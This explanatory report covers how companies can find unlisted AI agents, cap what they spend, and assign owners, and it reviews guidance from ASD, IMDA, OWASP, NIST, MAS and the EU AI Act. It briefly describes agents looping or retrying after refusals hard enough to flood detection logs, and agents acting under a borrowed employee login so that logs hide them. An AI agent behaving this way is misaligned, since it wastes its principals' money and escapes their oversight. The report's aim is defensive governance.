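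To compare the lists, the company has to recognise the same agent in each. The invoice checker might be a string of characters in the list of keys, "job 4471" in the scheduler and "Finance helper" in the mail system. Matching these is easier if every credential includes the agent's inventory identifier, but unlisted agents don't have one. Someone may have to match them by other evidence, such as the same creator or a burst of activity at 2 a.m. in all three places.

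There is little evidence of how well missing agents can be found and brought under limits. Oswal and Cadeddu have written and tested software that searches code for agents, but nothing in their running system uses it yet.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

A company could estimate how many agents it has using capture and recapture, a standard statistical method that ecologists use when they can't count every animal in an area. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and check how many are marked. The company would use two discovery sources in place of the two catches.

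Suppose a review of credentials finds 400 agents, a review of software permissions finds 300, and 200 appear in both. The company then knows of 500 agents (400 + 300 − 200). The permissions review found 200 of the 400 agents with credentials, which is half of them. If it also found half of all the agents, its 300 are half the total:

estimated total = found by the first × found by the second / found by both = 400 × 300 / 200 = 600.

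About 100 agents therefore remain unseen. The 95% range for the total, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 565 to 635, so the company should expect between 65 and 135 unseen agents.

That range is only valid if being found by one source makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be found by the other. In practice both sources tend to find the same well-behaved agents. Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 500 run on company platforms and 500 on obscure ones. Each source independently finds 80% of the first group and 20% of the second:

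| | Found by each source | Found by both |
|---|---|---|
| 500 agents on company platforms | 400 | 320 |
| 500 agents on obscure platforms | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 340 |

The formula gives 500 × 500 / 340, or about 735 agents. The company knows of 660, so it concludes that about 75 remain unseen, but the real number is 340.

The error is worse when some agents can't appear in either source. If the company in the first example also had 400 agents on personal accounts that touched no company system, both reviews would find the same agents as before. The estimate would still be 600, but the true number would be 1,000.

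The estimate can also be too high. Code searches mostly find developers' agents, and a low-code tool's records mostly list other staff's agents, so few agents appear in both even if together they cover nearly all of them. Failing to match records of the same agent also raises the estimate. If the company in the first example missed 20 of the 200 matches, it would calculate 400 × 300 / 180, or about 667. An agent created or deleted between the two reviews would also appear in only one, so both should cover the same dates.

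To help test the estimate of 600 agents, the company could pick 20 teams at random and ask them to show every agent they use. If the estimate is right, the 500 known agents are 83% of the total, so about 50 of every 60 agents the teams show should already be known. If only 36 of 60 are known, the total is closer to 833. The check depends on teams being willing to show their agents, and they may not be if they expect to lose them.

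### What to do with an agent once found

The company needs to find the agent's owner, but it shouldn't wait until then to set a limit. Suppose an unlisted agent has spent at most $15 a day over the past month. A temporary hard limit of $30 a day is unlikely to interrupt it. If the agent's spending then gets out of control during the three weeks it takes to find the owner, it can spend at most $630, compared with $25,200 if it spent $50 an hour without a limit. Like any exception, the temporary limit should have an end date.

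But if calls made with the key come from an unfamiliar country or go to a model the company never uses, the key may have been stolen, and the company should revoke it at once.

Shared keys need more care, because a limit on the key affects every program that uses it. The company can give each known program its own capped key and then watch for anything still using the old one, which will be either an unlisted agent or a program that somebody forgot to move. It can then lower the old key's cap in stages before revoking it.

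The search for an agent's owner can start with whoever created its key, granted its permission or last edited it. If that person has left, the people who receive the agent's output may know more. If nobody responds, briefly pausing the agent between runs will often prompt the owner to come forward, unless the agent runs only at certain times of year.

When many agents turn up at once, Baum suggests classifying them by the risk of their behaviour and by "blast radius", the damage they could do with the access they have. An agent that can pay suppliers should come before one that summarises meetings, even if the second costs more to run.

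The company then has three options for each agent. It can register a useful agent by giving it an owner, an inventory entry and a permanent limit. It should replace a useful agent that runs where the company can't set a cap, such as on an employee's personal account. The employee can rebuild the agent on the company's platform, and the company then removes the old agent's access to company data. It should stop an agent that nobody needs, such as the invoice checker after the company bought accounting software.

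### Limits that work without an inventory

Some limits apply to an agent even if nobody knows it exists. The simplest is a spending cap on the company's whole account with a model provider. It covers every agent that uses the account, but it can't stop one faulty agent without stopping the rest. The earlier fleet of 1,000 agents normally spends $10,000 a day under a total cap of $20,000. An unlisted agent that wastes $50 an hour adds $1,200 a day, so the fleet stays under the cap and the waste can continue indefinitely. If a much larger fault pushes spending to the cap, all the other agents stop too.

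The company can improve on this by giving listed agents their own projects and budgets, and leaving all other use of the account in a single project with a cap of, say, $200 a day. Unlisted agents can then spend at most $200 a day between them, and a fault in one can't stop a listed agent. It can still stop another unlisted agent that does something important, which gives its owner a reason to register it.

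The stricter option is for gateways and company systems to refuse any unregistered credential. This also stops useful agents that nobody has listed, perhaps in the middle of a month-end close. A trial period without refusals can find many of these agents first.

Recording refusals can also help operators find agents missing from the inventory. When an agent in Oswal and Cadeddu's system attempts an undefined action, the system refuses it and records the attempt so that an operator can decide whether to allow the action in future. These records reveal unexpected actions by agents that identify themselves, but a gateway could record unregistered credentials in the same way.

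Oswal and Cadeddu warn that a refused agent may retry much harder than a person would. If an agent retried once a second for eight hours, a log with one row per attempt would gain 28,800 rows, and the agent could fill up the detection system. Their system instead keeps one row for each type of action in each organisation. It records the names of the details the agent submitted, such as "recipient", but not their values, because nobody has yet decided whether those are confidential.

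Few companies seem ready to refuse so much automatically. When an agent exceeds its scope, 11% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey block the action automatically, 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry.

None of these limits affects the cost of an agent that an employee runs on a personal account. Refusing access can keep that agent away from the company's data, but the employee still pays the bill and may later claim it as an expense.

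### Bans and approved routes

A company could instead forbid employees to create agents without permission. Gartner argues that blocking or restricting agents isn't a long-term solution, because employees who can't work in the approved tools will probably use unapproved ones, which are riskier. IBM argues that people will follow the rules without much enforcement if the approved route is easier than the alternatives.

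Both arguments are plausible, but neither Gartner nor IBM gives measurements to support them. SAP LeanIX found that 77% of companies restrict agents in some way and 72% require a prior review, yet only about half have even partial visibility. Restrictions and poor visibility therefore often coexist, but the restrictions may not have caused the poor visibility, since companies may also restrict agents because they can't see them.

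The choice depends largely on how many people would evade a ban. Suppose 100 employees each want an agent. If there is an easy approved route, 90 use it and 10 set up unlisted agents. At the earlier rates, a capped agent has an expected loss of 10 cents a month, and an uncapped one that goes unnoticed for 30 days has an expected loss of $36. The total is $369 a month, nearly all of it from the 10 unlisted agents. Under a ban, each employee who evades it adds $36, so the ban leads to a smaller loss only if at most 10 of the 100 evade it. The company would also lose whatever work the agents prevented by the ban would have done.

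This comparison counts only wasted spending, and in some systems a single wrong action could cost far more. A payment system, a customer database or a factory's controls shouldn't accept an unregistered agent just because its creator might otherwise build one elsewhere. Gartner's argument is also weaker for these systems. An employee who can't get a writing assistant approved can easily use another one, but an agent on a personal account can't pay the company's suppliers unless it has access to the payment system.

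APRA criticized firms for relying on policies they couldn't enforce, which supports using technical refusal in such systems. A company can also offer an easy approved route for ordinary work and ask for a review only when an agent needs access to a sensitive system.

Refusing access to unlisted agents can still fail if an employee with access to the payment system gives an agent their own login. Oswal and Cadeddu note that every later log will show the agent's actions as the employee's. APRA found that firms' identity systems hadn't yet adjusted to AI agents. Until they do, a payment system can require confirmation from a person's phone before each payment, which an agent with only a borrowed password can't give.

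## What do governments and standards bodies ask for, and who is answerable for an agent?

Several governments and standards bodies now advise organisations to list their agents and make a person accountable for each one. They give less attention to what an agent may spend. The two most comprehensive documents, one from six cyber security agencies and one from Singapore, don't make a spending cap a condition of creating an agent. Most of this is advice, which a company can ignore without breaking the law.

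### A registry at the design stage, limits during operation

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, published in May 2026, recommends that organisations give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. Under the guidance, organisations should keep these identities in a trusted registry, tie each one to an approved role, and periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. They should refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

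Refusal stops an unlisted agent that tries to use a company system. The comparison can also find unlisted agents that never try to use one, as long as the company looks for them outside the registry. The agencies don't say how often to repeat the comparison, although unlisted agents accumulate in between.

The agencies also recommend fail-safe defaults, which make an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. In many of the endless loops described earlier, the agent instead tried again after every failure. But a model may not detect its own uncertainty, so the program around it needs a rule, such as stopping after three consecutive errors.

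The advice on resource use comes much later, under performance monitoring in the part on operating agents. The agencies recommend limiting it with controls such as rate limits, which can interrupt long-running tasks. A checklist at the end also includes rate limiting among the things to build before introducing agents. The agencies don't mention caps on money or model tokens, and they don't recommend refusing to create an agent that has no limit.

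A company could therefore follow all the advice on registries and still have unbounded agents. A rate limit might not help much, because it caps the speed of an agent's actions but not their total. If the invoice checker were limited to ten lookups a minute at 50 cents each, it could still spend $7,200 a day.

The agencies address the design part mainly to developers and the operation part to vendors and operators. A developer who reads only the design part would build the registry but leave the limits for someone else to add later.

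### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents. IMDA released the first version in January, published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

IMDA recommends limiting an agent at the design stage by restricting the tools and systems it can reach, how freely it can plan its work, and how much it can affect if it malfunctions. IMDA prefers limits that the system enforces over instructions in a prompt. Its design limits don't cover money, tokens or running time.

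Version 1.5, issued four months after version 1.0, gives much firmer advice on identity and comes much closer to requiring an inventory of agents. Version 1.0 suggested only that an organisation might have to link each agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent. IMDA now recommends doing so. It also recommends that a central system issue and track all agent identities and their permissions, so that the organisation can remove those it no longer needs. Its reason is "agent sprawl", the uncontrolled growth in the number of agents without central management. Permissions should now generally expire after a set time or session. IMDA moved only slightly towards limiting consumption, by including rate limits as an example of a control on running agents.

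If an agent's identity leads only to a supervising agent or a department, the company still has to name a person who can take responsibility for the agent's bills and answer the phone at 2 a.m.

Two case studies in the new version come closer to hard limits than the advice does. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy technology company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, a named person, the human resources director, issues a credential that caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin were 5%, the agent could transfer at most $525,000. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The cap applies to what the agent pays out, not to what it costs to run.

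Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Two automatic checks assess the agent's output, and the agent revises it. If the output hasn't passed both checks within three iterations, the system ends the attempt. This limit covers the whole cycle of writing and checking, which some of the programs that Hou and colleagues studied did not cap.

### OWASP and NIST

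OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers resource use most directly. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends quotas and rate limits for each user, timeouts for resource-intensive operations, and managing resources so that no single user or request takes too much.

These measures suit a chatbot well, but a quota on users' requests is a weak limit on an agent. If a user may send ten requests a day and each can lead to 400 steps, the user can cause 4,000 steps without exceeding the quota. An agent run by a scheduler may have no user, so the organisation also has to count the calls the agent makes.

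OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications has no entry devoted to resource use. The closest entries cover tool misuse, cascading failures and rogue agents.

NIST, the US standards institute, is working mainly on identity. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on agents and published a concept paper on identity and authorisation, which drew more than 600 responses. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

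Those responses helped to shape ten principles that NIST published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record that the agent can't alter should show what it did.

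The person who launched an agent isn't always the person answerable for it now. Tracing the invoice checker to its launch would lead to the accountant, who has moved to another department. The company needs the launch record for investigations and a current owner to make decisions about the agent.

NIST accepts that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It has not yet produced its practice guide, which will show example systems built from commercially available products, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* (2026).

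Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary, predicts that the initiative will produce voluntary guidelines, which NIST would coordinate rather than mandate. That description fits better than the commentary's other one, which calls the initiative the moment when agent risk becomes a compliance obligation. The guidelines could still matter in practice if customers write them into contracts.

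### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but it imposes no general duty to list agents or cap what they use. Its closest rules concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under the text adopted in 2024, an organisation that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public authorities must also register their use of many of these systems in an EU database. The system's maker must give the people overseeing it a way to stop it, but this safeguard depends on someone using it.

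In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so an organisation should check which ones already apply to it. The invoice checker probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act still gives companies an indirect reason to keep an inventory, because they can't tell whether any of their agents are high-risk without knowing what those agents do.

US law requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Small Business Administration failed to do so for several years. The requirement doesn't apply to private companies.

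Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has gone further for the firms it supervises. Its guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and explicitly include AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that from October 2027, a bank should have an inventory of its AI uses, including approved uses and the people accountable. Because the inventory lists uses, the 12 factory copies of an invoice checker might need only one entry.

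A bank that departs from the AI risk management guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) doesn't commit an offence, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses the bank's risk. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

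| Document | Status | List agents | Name an owner | Set resource limits | Set them before the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice | Yes, and refuse any that are missing | In part; policies should define who owns the risk | Yes, such as rate limits | Only rate limiting, as a general preparation |
| IMDA's framework, version 1.5 | Advice | Yes, in a central system | Yes, but it can be a department or another agent | Rate limits, as an example | No; its design limits cover tools, autonomy and impact |
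| OWASP's entry on consumption | Advice | No | No | Yes; quotas, rate limits and timeouts | Not as a condition of creation |
| NIST's ten principles | Advice | Each agent has its own identity | Whoever launched it | None in Biometric Update's summary | None in the summary |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectation, from October 2027 | AI uses, not necessarily each agent | Yes | None in press reports | None in press reports |
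| EU AI Act | Binding law | Public authorities register many high-risk uses | People to oversee high-risk systems | No | No |

A company that wants limits set at creation therefore has to require them itself. It could combine the six agencies' registry with OWASP's limits by refusing to register any agent without a hard spending limit.

### Who answers for what

IMDA gives an example of how an organisation might divide responsibility for agents. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Cyber security teams define basic safeguards and secure templates. Users follow the rules and report problems.

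One of IMDA's case studies describes a similar division of responsibility for an agent system that drafts reports at PwC Singapore. A use case owner confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls, the company's AI Factory builds and monitors the system, and specialists check its drafts. Neither IMDA's illustration nor PwC's division specifies who sets a spending limit or who pays the bill.

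A company can fill this gap by giving each decision about money to a particular person:

| Decision | Who answers for it | What that person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| The default and the maximum | The head of the team that runs the agent platform | How often agents reach the default, and how much the whole fleet could lose |
| An individual agent's limit | The agent's owner, in the department that uses its work | What the agent spends and which tasks it leaves unfinished |
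| An exception | The manager who holds that department's budget | The reason, the end date and how much room the fleet's total cap leaves |
| The bill | The same manager | The cost of each agent separately |

Senior leaders should decide how much the company is willing to lose across the whole fleet. They can't review 1,000 individual limits, but they can set a total of, say, $20,000 a day and leave the platform team to enforce it. They should also decide on any exception that would take the fleet over that total.

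The owner shouldn't approve their own exception. A second person helps only if they consider the request. IMDA suggests tracking how often human reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take, and the same measures would work for exceptions. If a manager approves 49 of 50 requests in ten seconds each, the approvals are probably automatic. A high approval rate alone is weaker evidence, since the requests may all be reasonable. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the approver can't be reached. The invoice checker would then keep its $20 cap until morning.

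Several agents with different owners may work on one task. The six agencies describe a chain of agents that approves payments, in which it is hard to tell which agent caused a mistake. The company should therefore also name one owner for the whole task, who answers for its total cost even if every agent stayed within its own limit.

Buying an agent from a vendor doesn't transfer this responsibility. Under the MAS guidelines, a bank remains accountable for AI that a third party provides. IMDA recommends that the contract state who is responsible for what. The contract should also cover who pays for a runaway agent, because a vendor that charges by usage earns more when a customer's agent gets stuck in a loop. AWS reduced the bill in the DN42 incident, but the operator had no guarantee beforehand that it would.

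### When the person who sets the limit doesn't pay or see the work

Suppose the platform team sets the limit for 1,000 agents like the invoice checker, and senior managers judge the team only on how much money runaways waste. In the earlier example, lowering the cap from $20 a night to $10 saves 12 cents per agent a year in runaway losses but costs about $495 in staff time. Across the fleet, that saves the company $120 and costs other departments about $495,000. The team would still look slightly better for choosing $10, because the cost falls on people whose work it doesn't see.

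If the owners set the limits but the money comes from a central budget, the caps will tend to be too high. In the same example, the invoice checker never needed more than $27 in 200 nights, so a cap of $40 leaves plenty of room. But an owner who doesn't pay has no reason to prefer $40 to $400. If all 1,000 owners choose $400 and the fleet has no total cap, a fault that affects every agent could cost $400,000 in a night instead of $40,000. At the earlier 1% chance of such a fault each month, the higher caps add about $43,000 to the company's expected loss each year and allow almost no additional work.

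Charging each department for its own agents gives owners a reason to choose lower caps. But one department's runaway agent can still use up the fleet's total cap and stop everyone else's agents, so the platform team still has to set a maximum. That team should answer for false stops as well as losses, so that it has a reason to raise a default that is too low.

A department can also pay for an agent without knowing what it does. At $6 a night, the invoice checker costs about $2,190 a year. If that is part of one large bill for model use, the manager who pays won't notice it. The staff who use the new accounting software know that nobody needs the agent's list any more, but they never see its cost. A monthly statement for each agent would show the manager that the invoice checker had cost about $180 and that nobody had opened its list.
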